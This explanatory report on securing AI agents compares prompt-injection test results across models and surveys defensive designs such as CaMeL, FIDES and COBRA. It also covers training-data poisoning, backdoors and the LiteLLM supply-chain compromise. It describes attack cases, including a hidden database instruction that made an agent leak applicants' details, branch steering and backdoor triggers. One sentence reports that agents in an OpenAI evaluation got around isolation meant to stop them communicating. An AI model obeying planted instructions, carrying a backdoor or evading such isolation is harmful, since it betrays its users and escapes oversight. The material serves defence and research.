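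Anthropic says that the two layers of auto mode fail independently, but it published only their combined result, which doesn't show whether they do. For Opus 4.8, auto mode cut the number of successful browser attacks from about 406 to 1. Two independent filters that each missed one attack in twenty would produce that reduction, but so would one excellent filter and one useless one. Probes alone helped much less in the other tests. In coding, they cut the attack success rate for Opus 5 by about two-thirds. In computer use, the number of scenarios breached stayed at one for Opus 5 and rose from seven to eight for Opus 4.8.

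*The Decoder*'s headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, overstates the evidence. Zero failures in 129 scenarios would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 2.3% of scenarios, at the 95% confidence level, if the scenarios were a random sample of what agents meet. Anthropic instead chose them for their strong attacks, which makes the result more impressive. But the result applies only to auto mode. Anthropic's Cowork product always runs probes, and Anthropic did not include probes alone in the browser test, so there is no figure for people who use Cowork without auto mode.

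Attacks can succeed much more often when the attacker is able to try repeatedly. Without safeguards, 0.56% of coding attacks on Opus 5 succeeded, but an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded in 13 of 40 scenarios. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded about 1% of the time in the older browser test. On a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, the success rate against Opus 4.5 was 4.7% for a single strong attack, 33.6% within 10 attempts and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. For Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reported that the success rate in a screen-based test rose from 17.8% to 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

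Gray Swan has since built a harder benchmark with the British and American government AI institutes and several developers. It replays 1,130 contest attacks in 28 scenarios. Anthropic published the results below for its own models without extra safeguards and for competitors' models as the public can use them. The last column, from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, gives the average success rate of indirect attacks in OpenAI's own tests.

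| Model | Gray Swan, 1 attempt | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | OpenAI's own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 2.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 5.9% | – |
| Meta Muse Spark | – | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 20.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | 30.4% | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 43.9% | 2.94% |

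The three GPT-5.6 models rank in opposite orders in OpenAI's tests and Gray Swan's. Luna did best in OpenAI's tests and by far the worst in Gray Swan's. A company that relied on only one set of tests could choose the model that did worst in the other.

The Gray Swan column also provides an outside check on GPT-Red's results. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, did barely better (20.0%) than GPT-5.5 (20.8%). GPT-5.5 had trained against weaker predecessors of GPT-Red, so it is not an untrained baseline. A competitor published these numbers, and they cover only 28 scenarios, but the large improvement against OpenAI's own attacker seems to have carried over poorly to attacks from elsewhere.

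GPT-5.6 Sol failed 3.1% of the time on a single attempt. If attempts were independent, it would have a 38% chance of failing at least once in 15 attempts, almost twice the measured 20.0%. Its failures probably cluster in certain scenarios where attacks succeed repeatedly. An average rate may therefore greatly understate the risk to a user whose daily tasks resemble those scenarios.

The benchmark's weakness is that it uses a fixed list of attacks. Adaptive attackers have since broken most of the twelve published defences that *The Attacker Moves Second* re-tested. Anthropic's coding test has a milder form of the same problem because its attacker trained only on earlier models before attacking Opus 5. An attacker who practised on Opus 5 itself would probably do better.

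Results for newer models are harder to compare. Opus 5.5 ties with Fable 5.1 for the lowest rate of any model tested on a Gray Swan benchmark, according to the launch page that Digital Matters quotes. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a similar improvement in the cheaper Haiku 5.5. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the German IT company ctsd, gives failure rates on indirect attacks of 8.5% for Astra and 4.8% for Opus 5. Yet OpenAI calls Astra significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed 3.77% of the time in OpenAI's August tests. ctsd's figure and OpenAI's claim can both be true only if the percentages come from different tests.

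Anthropic's figures are the most useful to a buyer because they show how the attack success rate changes with the surface, the number of attempts and the safeguards. OpenAI's averages show whether its models are improving against its own attacker. The Gray Swan result for Meta comes from a competitor, as does one for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic says the Gemini result is not directly comparable because the contest that supplied the attacks had included that model. Comparisons within one test, such as Opus 4.8 with Opus 5, are sound, but those between makers are much weaker. None of the percentages measures the chance that a given owner's assistant will be hijacked.

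Anthropic argues that its tests are harsher than real life, since a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's setup and risks detection with every attempt. That is reasonable for an attack on one particular person. But GPT-Red practised on a simulated vending machine before it attacked the real one, and a criminal can likewise buy a subscription, practise in private, then put the finished text on a public page and wait. A single attempt on Opus 5 without extra safeguards succeeds 0.2% of the time, so a page read by 10,000 such agents would hijack about 20 of them. To protect their owners, developers need limits that hold even when an attack succeeds, such as information-flow control, in which ordinary software restricts where data from each source may go.

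## Limiting what a hijacked assistant can do

Developers can limit the damage from a model that occasionally follows planted instructions. Ordinary software controls which tools the assistant can use and can check each action before it takes effect. These safeguards mean the assistant can do less or has to ask its owner more questions.

### At most two of three powers

Willison calls the combination that made EchoLeak possible the "lethal trifecta": private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns it into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in any one session:

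- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not act without a person's approval or some other reliable check.

Meta's example is an assistant that manages an inbox. Its developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, deny it access to real data, or let it send mail only to trusted recipients or after the owner has checked the draft. An agent can also give up one capability before gaining another in the same session. For example, it could browse the web first, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal systems.

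The hypothetical kitchen assistant has all three properties. Its maker could have it handle email in a session with no access to the lock or the card. The same kind of separation would also have stopped calendar invitations from getting Gemini to open an apartment's windows.

The rule is easy to check but coarse. It lets an agent read the open web and make changes as long as it cannot access anything sensitive, so its protection depends on what the developer counts as sensitive. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not prevent misinformation in an agent's answers, and that it can fail when a user confirms a warning blindly. Many popular products, apparently including Meta's own Muse, also need the exception.

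### Six ways to restrict an agent

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the stricter principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The paper describes six designs that come close to meeting this principle by giving up some of the agent's flexibility.

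| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Very little, but the agent can do only what is on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside data | Change the content of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get a false document counted as an invoice |
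| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text without tools | Supply a false value, such as a wrong address |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a complete program, which ordinary software runs | Change the content that passes through the program |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Plant text in the data that the model still reads |

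Context minimisation is meant to defend against a different attacker, the user. A customer might try to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. If the model turns the request into a database search and the software then deletes the request, the customer's persuasive text is no longer in the model's context when it writes its offer.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. They therefore recommend building agents for particular jobs. This approach suits a bank's customer service bot better than Muse or Dots, which people buy because they can do almost anything.

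### CaMeL, one request at a time

CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, uses the code-then-execute pattern and adds rules about where data may go. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes how the system handles a user's request to send Bob the document he asked for at the last meeting. The user adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes.

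1. A planning model reads the request but none of the user's files. It writes a short program that finds the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. When the program needs the name and the address, the interpreter gives the notes to a reading model that has no tools. The reading model returns the two values, and the planning model never sees them.
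4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with the people who may read it. Any value derived from the notes inherits their tag, so the address counts as untrusted.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. A sensible policy for email is to send without asking only if the recipient is someone the user already trusts.

Suppose an outsider has edited the notes. The table compares CaMeL under this policy with Willison's plain dual LLM pattern (2023), which has no tags.

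| What the outsider plants in the notes | Dual LLM | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to forward the whole mailbox | Nothing happens, because the program has no such step | The same |
| A false address for Bob | The document goes to the outsider | The interpreter asks the user first |
| The address of another trusted contact | The document goes to the wrong person | The same, unless the document's tag excludes that contact |
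| The name of a different document | Bob gets the wrong file | The same, unless that file's tag excludes Bob |

CaMeL cannot distinguish a false address from the real one. Both come from the notes, so unless Bob is already a trusted contact, the interpreter asks the user in either case. CaMeL guarantees that the user will be asked before the document goes to an unknown address, but not that the user will read the question carefully.

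Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. The DeepMind researchers wrote that CaMeL does not fully solve prompt injection, partly because of this work and partly because users tire of approving actions. The design could also protect privacy. Reading is easier than planning, so a small model on the user's own device could read the notes, and the company that runs the planning model would never see them.

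### FIDES and the use of labels

CaMeL's planning model has to write the whole plan in advance, so it handles requests such as "do the tasks on my to-do list" poorly, because the list determines the steps. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) presents FIDES, which plans one step at a time. When a tool returns untrusted text, the software stores it under a name such as "email 1" and gives the planning model only the name, which the model can pass to another tool without seeing the text.

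The model can also issue a request to open the text. From then on, the software treats the whole conversation as untrusted and blocks any consequential action that the policy reserves for trusted conversations. Opening an email is therefore safe, but the agent may not be able to do much afterwards.

FIDES labels data in two ways. An integrity label records whether the data is trusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. If the agent combines *x* and *y* into a new text *z*, then *z* is trusted only if both sources are, and

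$$\text{readers}(z)=\text{readers}(x)\cap\text{readers}(y)$$

If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one report, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may receive a summary of both. The software can block an email of the summary to Ann even if an attacker has tricked the model into trying to send it.

FIDES can let outside data influence a plan without showing the planning model that data, by restricting the form of an answer. For example, if the owner wants the agent to create a calendar event when an email asks for a meeting, a reading model without tools answers yes or no, and the planning model sees only that answer. One word is too short to carry an instruction, but a hostile email can still cause the wrong answer. It could also cause a summary to be empty, because the policy controls actions and doesn't check whether text is accurate. An outsider who can watch which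 tools the agent uses might also infer something about the private data that led to those choices.

### What the guarantees cost on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark, measures both security and usefulness. It contains 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack messaging software, and plants attacks in the data that the agent's tools return. Costa and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o, which is now several generations old. The last column shows the average of the results without attacks across the four kinds of software.

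| Agent | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 152 | 84% |
| Labels and policy checks only | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 50% |

The policy checks stop the attacks, but on their own they halve the number of completed tasks. Hiding untrusted text recovers about 8 percentage points of task completion, or 16 with o1, a model that reasons before it acts. Many of the remaining failures were by design. For example, several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

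Two choices by the researchers favour FIDES. They marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels matched the attacks perfectly, while a real developer has to guess where attacks will come from. They also didn't count an attack as successful, even where AgentDojo had, if it only altered some text or if the policy allowed the action. The zeros therefore mean that no attack broke the policy, though some attacks may still have had an effect.

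AgentDojo's attacks are also fixed. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with an automated attacker that revised each injection over six rounds, with the previous version's success or failure as its only feedback. Against the small model GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence. PIGuard, a classifier that had blocked every fixed attack, let 28.0% of the revised ones through. DRIFT restricts the agent to a plan but also relies on a language model to spot conflicting instructions, and the attack success rate against it rose from 2.6% to 6.4%.

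CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall, but it also caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed on four of the five models. Progent and ROPE reduced task completion by at most 7 points. Progent limits which tool calls the agent may make for a given request, and ROPE checks whether sensitive values, such as a payee, trace back to the user. Ma and several colleagues also built ROPE, so its good results need independent confirmation.

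Revised attacks got past PIGuard 17.3% of the time when the user's request named the action and all its details, but 54.2% of the time when the request left the action to outside content, such as a to-do list on a web page. In the second case, an attacker can add an item to the list without writing anything that looks like an order. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the success rate at or below 11% for every type of request, mostly by refusing to let outside content choose an action that changes anything. A user who delegates a whole to-do list therefore gets either a risky agent or one that leaves much of the list undone.

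### Teams of agents

Companies increasingly split work among several agents, and CaMeL's guarantee no longer holds when they do. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave each agent in a small team its own copy of CaMeL. A coordinating agent had to get job applicants' details from a database agent and have a messaging agent send a summary to a colleague, Julie.

The coordinating agent correctly treated the database's contents as untrusted data. But it then included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, whose planning model treated the entire request as coming from its user. The messaging agent therefore followed an instruction, which the researchers had hidden in the database, to also send the applicants' details to an outside address.

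The proposed repair, multi-CaMeL, sends the request and the data through separate channels, much as a parameterised query does for a database. The interpreter blocks any request that contains text from a tool. On a version of AgentDojo for teams, with five models and 949 attacks on each, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in every agent, and 0% with multi-CaMeL.

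On AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for teams of agents, Individual CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The separate channels lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models. Stronger models probably lose less because they are better at writing programs without seeing the data first.

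Better models also weaken the case for CaMeL, because they resist more attacks by themselves. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without it, so on this benchmark adding CaMeL would have reduced the number of tasks completed without stopping any more attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the fixed attacks may have been too weak. The Gray Swan results support this warning, since attackers who could try repeatedly got past the same model. CaMeL is most useful where an attacker can keep trying and a single success would be expensive, as in a company's payment system.

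### Agents that click

Policies are harder to write for an agent that works through the screen. "Send email" has a clear meaning, but a click might open a preview or confirm a bank transfer, depending on what is under the pointer. A planning model that has no access to the screen also has to plan for everything that might appear on it.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write out these possibilities as branches, for example one for a page with a cookie notice and one for a page without. The plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 and 4 for AgentDojo tasks. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the protected agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models, which is a heavy loss for a product meant to be convenient.

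An attacker still cannot add a step to the plan but can influence which branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their tests, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan already included a step for dismissing such notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and landed on the attacker's site.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) found that the isolated planner gave almost no protection against branch steering, which succeeded in 87.8% of 74 test configurations, compared with 90.5% for an ordinary agent. The paper's own system, COBRA, attaches limits to every branch before the agent sees the screen. For example, a branch for dismissing a cookie notice might permit requests only to the shop the user named. Ordinary software then checks the web requests that a click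 produces, since these show what the click actually does.

COBRA stopped every attack in the team's benchmark and kept 97% of the performance on ordinary tasks. On four benchmarks published by other researchers, it stopped 1,289 of 1,312 attacks. Its controls are most precise when it has an approved description of the operations a site offers. Without one, it can restrict only which sites the agent contacts. It also cannot confirm that what the agent sees is true, so an attacker can still steer the agent between outcomes that the user has allowed.

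### Sandboxes and lists of permitted sites

Simpler limits are available today and need no second model. Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its job requires. For example, an assistant that only summarises email should not be able to delete it. A sandbox is an environment in which a program can reach only certain files and network addresses. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend sandboxes for every agent, whichever pattern it uses.

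A sandbox applies fixed rules, even though the danger of an action depends on the data involved. Fetching a public web page is normally harmless, but EchoLeak showed that a web address can carry confidential text. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a list that simply allows or blocks each site is either insecure or too strict. Allowing a site also lets the agent read everything strangers have written there, which is most of the content on a code-sharing site such as GitHub. Read-only access to the web doesn't prevent leaks, because a site's owner can record every address the agent requests.

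Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Sophos, a security company, points out that some products leave the sandbox off by default. It quotes the documentation of one such agent, OpenClaw, which describes its sandbox as "not a perfect security boundary". In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation got around the isolation meant to keep them from communicating.

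### Do people read what they approve?

Nearly every design here falls back on asking the user for approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, long asked before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless.

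In a more revealing test, which disguised a dangerous command, people stopped it 143 times out of 1,053, or 13.6%, according to the software vendor Hyrax's account of Anthropic's data. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier in Anthropic's auto mode stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, and did not get worse as the session went on.

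Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most of the questions with the classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. The test also involved programmers judging commands that are hard to read. A question such as "Send $200 to this account?" is easier to judge, and people may take it more seriously. The same users rejected 39% of the longer plans Claude Code proposed, which suggests they do read when asked about the substance of the work. Still, a confirmation that catches one dangerous command in seven is a weak last defence. The classifier is much better, but it missed 116 of the commands, so it cannot guarantee safety either.

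Labels can reduce the number of questions, because the software needs to ask only when it can't establish that an action is safe. Flowsh, from Microsoft and German researchers, uses labels this way on the command line, where one short command can start many programs. While a command runs, Flowsh records which files and sites the command reads, and it holds back changes to files until the command has finished. It checks network requests before they leave, because they can't be undone. The labels stay with the files, so text that an agent saved from a web page still counts as untrusted in a later session.

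In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to compare published research with a confidential design. One of the papers contains an instruction to install a program that would send the design to an attacker. A loose sandbox allows this, while a strict one prevents the agent from doing the comparison. Flowsh lets the harmless steps run and asks about the installation, warning the user that it could overwrite protected files and leak confidential data.

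Compared with a loose sandbox that asks whenever it cannot guarantee safety, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task in office work and 22.5 times fewer on a command-line benchmark. Its completion rates were 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points lower, respectively. With no user to ask, it still stopped all the attacks in the test. If Anthropic's figures carried over, users who were asked about 10 questions instead of 60 would block 17% of dangerous commands instead of 5%. Most dangerous commands would still get through if the user were the only safeguard.

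*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes Prudentia, which builds on FIDES and gives the planning model information about the policies so that it can look for a route that needs no approval. With o4-mini, Prudentia completed 73.2% of AgentDojo tasks with about 19 approvals in total, while FIDES completed 75.7% with about 37. Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a whole document. If an email contains ten errands, the user approves the email once and the agent carries out all ten.

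One answer then authorises everything in the email, including any instruction the user overlooked. Kolluri and colleagues report that no attack succeeded, but they assumed a person would notice and stop any harmful action the software asked about. Anthropic's testers stopped fewer than one in seven such actions.

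## Poisoned data and compromised components

CaMeL and FIDES treat outside text as suspect but assume the planning model hasn't been compromised. If someone tampered with the model before its release, it could write an outsider's address into the plan, and the software would probably treat that address as trusted. An attacker can tamper with a product at any point in its supply chain, which consists of the people and companies that provide its data, models and code.

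The maker of the hypothetical kitchen assistant probably did not train the language model, write most of the software around it, or build the tools it connects to. The table covers the product's development from the first data to the finished speaker.

| Stage | What an outsider could alter | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Collected data | Web pages that a crawler will copy | The company that assembles the data, if it inspects them |
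| Training | The code or settings, after breaking in or from inside an outsourced service | The developer's security staff |
| Fine-tuning | Examples or ratings from contractors, or a ready-made data set | The developer who adapts the model |
| Model file | A copy on a public download site | Anyone who compares it with the original |
| Software library | A new release, using stolen publishing credentials | The library's maintainers, or researchers who scan new releases |
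| Connected tool | The tool's code or description, after the owner has approved it | The assistant's maker, if it checks for changes |
| Stored memory | Notes that the assistant saves while reading hostile content | The owner, if the product displays them |

The speaker's owner appears only in the last row, and has to rely on other people for everything above it.

### How poisoning plants a backdoor

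Data poisoning means planting material in a model's training data. Sometimes this makes the model worse at everything, and its developer can detect the decline by monitoring accuracy. A backdoor is harder to find because the planted behaviour appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

Researchers demonstrated the first backdoor of this kind in 2017, according to NIST. They added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training pictures and changed their labels. Training teaches a model to use whatever predicts the label, so the classifier learned to connect the patch with the false label. It still classified pictures without the patch correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the problem. Researchers later used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition.

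There have been few real cases of data poisoning. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than 24 hours. Spammers sent millions of emails to retrain Gmail's spam filter in their favour, and someone submitted altered ransomware samples to the malware-checking service VirusTotal to make it misclassify the ransomware. All three systems kept learning from material the public sent them. Poisoning is otherwise difficult, because an attacker needs some control over the training.

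Outsiders can control a little of a large language model's training data, because developers collect text from all over the web. Some data sets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and replace its pages. To prevent this, the publisher can supply a cryptographic hash of each page, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the page. The hash doesn't help if the page was already poisoned when the publisher made the list.

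### Why 250 documents can be enough

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, normally on about 20 tokens (text fragments) per parameter, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

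The researchers chose a harmless behaviour to test: a model with the backdoor writes gibberish after a trigger phrase and normal text otherwise. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a run of random tokens. The researchers could measure the effect directly after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, whereas many other backdoors can only be measured after fine-tuning. They used perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

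The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and roughly 400 to 500 in the others. The last column below shows how many documents of the same length an attacker would have needed under the old assumption of 0.1%.

| Parameters | Tokens of training text | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents in 0.1% of the text |
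|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

Attackers need a nearly constant number of poisoned documents, so their work stays the same as the training text grows, and they have more places to plant the documents. If they needed a fixed percentage, larger models would be safer, because their developers use more text and attackers would have to plant more of it. Souly and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share when they made a model switch from English to German. In another experiment, they fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests when a prompt contained a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

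The study did not establish that 250 web pages could corrupt a commercial assistant. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that writing gibberish is much simpler than stealing data, and that the most advanced models are far larger than 13 billion parameters. Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any page into the training data, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make it longer.

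### From gibberish to an agent's actions

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a more dangerous backdoor, designed to make a model run a program of the attacker's choice, would survive later training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with poison making up 0.1% of the text. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer through typed commands.

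When the trigger was a company's name in an ordinary file path, the backdoor worked on 13.1% of test prompts in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. A rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it, worked on only 10.5% in the largest model. The ordinary trigger is more worrying because the victim's own files can set it off. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on tests of ordinary ability, so those tests did not reveal the backdoor.

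Hu and colleagues' 92.7% is the share of prompts for which the agent ran the command in at least one of 32 tries, so the average success rate per try could be as low as 8%. They also used about 500,000 poisoned documents, 2,000 times as many as in the gibberish study. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts. Making a model take dangerous actions therefore seems to require much more poison than making it produce gibberish, at least in models this small. But the success rate rose with model size in every configuration, and nobody has published a test of this kind on a model as large as those in commercial assistants.

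### When clean data activates the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data to a poisoned training set can strengthen the poison instead of diluting it. They used a known effect in which a model picks up a trait from text written by a copy of itself, even if the text is unrelated to the trait. They told one copy of a small language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second copy fine-tuned on those lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the second copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

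In the poisoned lists, the name and the number task always appear together, so training can link German to the task instead of the name. An ordinary conversation with Michael doesn't involve the task, so the German never appears. The clean lists contain the same task without any link to German, which leaves the name as the best explanation. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model:

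$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

Here *L* is the share of the trait that appears when someone uses the trigger, *n_p* is the number of poisoned examples and *n_c* the number of clean ones. The value *q*, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With constants of 50 and 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give an *L* of 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 3%. The researchers chose the constants for illustration, so the closeness of 76% to the measured 72% is not a test of the formula.

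The effect also occurred in an image classifier. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on 500 training pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The patch then made the classifier label 9.8% of other digits as 7. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch, that share rose to 60.5%.

A developer who tests a purchased data set by training on it alone could therefore find nothing wrong, then create a backdoor by combining it with good data. The experiments used small models and added the poison only during fine-tuning, so they don't show how often this would happen in a commercial product. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, likewise showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

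### Filtering data and scanning models

Data filters usually look for examples that differ from the rest. According to NIST, they work better when the poison makes up a fairly large share of the data, and are less effective against stealthy attacks. One early method removes any example that lowers the model's accuracy, but backdoor examples may not lower it. Filters also have to meet a very high standard because the number of poisoned documents an attack needs is nearly constant. If a filter catches 99% of poisoned documents, an attacker who plants 25,000 still gets 250 through.

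Scanners examine the finished model instead. Some search for a small pattern that reliably changes the model's answer to one particular label, because that pattern may be the trigger. This works best if the trigger is a fixed pattern in a fixed place. A language model's trigger could be any phrase or topic, and the person scanning doesn't know which behaviour to look for. Another method trains a second model to recognise backdoors, but it needs thousands of example models, and training that many at the size of a commercial chatbot would be unaffordable.

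A more basic obstacle is that, without assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data, according to research cited by NIST. A classifier learns to connect a yellow sticker with "speed limit" in the same way it learns to connect a red octagon with "stop", and only a person who knows what signs mean can tell which rule is wrong.

Certificates exist for poisoning too. To get one, the developer divides the training data into separate groups, trains one model on each, and takes a majority vote. Each poisoned example can affect only one model. If 100 models vote 80 to 20, an attacker needs at least 30 poisoned examples to force a tie, so 29 or fewer cannot change the answer. But 250 poisoned examples could corrupt all 100 models, and training even a few dozen separate large language models would be extremely expensive.

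Developers can also try to remove a backdoor by training the model further or deleting parts of the network, but researchers have made backdoors that survive both fine-tuning and safety training. NIST therefore advises treating the model as an untrusted component. Hu and colleagues recommend sandboxes, least privilege and checks on each action, which can stop a backdoored agent when it tries to carry out a harmful command. The same limits also contain prompt injection.

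### Model files that run code

A company that downloads a ready-made model also faces the conventional risk of running malicious code. Some file formats can contain program code as well as the model's parameters, and the computer runs that code when it opens the file. NIST's 2023 edition of the taxonomy lists this as a "deserialization vulnerability". Deserialization means turning a saved file back into something a program can use.

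Safer formats such as safetensors store only a model's parameters and a description of how to arrange them, so the file contains no code to run. They don't prevent backdoors, because a backdoor consists of ordinary parameters. Some models also need separate program files to work, and a company that runs those files still has to trust their supplier.

### The LiteLLM compromises

LiteLLM is a library that lets a program use many companies' language models through one interface. Developers install it 15 to 20 million times a week from PyPI, the public index of Python packages. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the project ran on its own software. Attackers had compromised Trivy and apparently used it to steal LiteLLM's publishing credentials.

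The malicious versions searched each computer for passwords and access keys and sent them to the attackers. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that attackers can use stolen keys to compromise more packages and describes a similar attack on another package, telnyx.

People and automated systems downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI reports that 2 hours and 32 minutes passed between upload and quarantine, while LiteLLM says about 40 minutes. At the usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, all versions combined would reach only about 68,000 installations in 40 minutes, so PyPI's figure fits the download count better. The number of victims is less certain, because automated systems may download a package many times. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) puts it at more than 2,500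 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines.

Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-to-run copy of the software, were not affected because the image specified exact versions of its components. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of all LiteLLM installations took whatever version was newest. It recommends lock files, which record the exact version and hash of every component, and a waiting period, such as three days, before installing anything new. Either measure would have prevented most of these infections. But waiting delays urgent security fixes, and it helps only if somebody else examines the new release in the meantime.

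PyPI and LiteLLM removed the malicious versions the same day. LiteLLM replaced its credentials, hired Google's Mandiant team to investigate, and compared earlier releases with their source code. An outside company, Veria Labs, also reviewed the last 20 versions and found no sign of compromise, according to LiteLLM (2026). On 30 March, the project released a clean version from a rebuilt publishing system, and it began signing its container images. Affected users had to delete the package and replace every password and key on the computer, because the attackers might already have copies.

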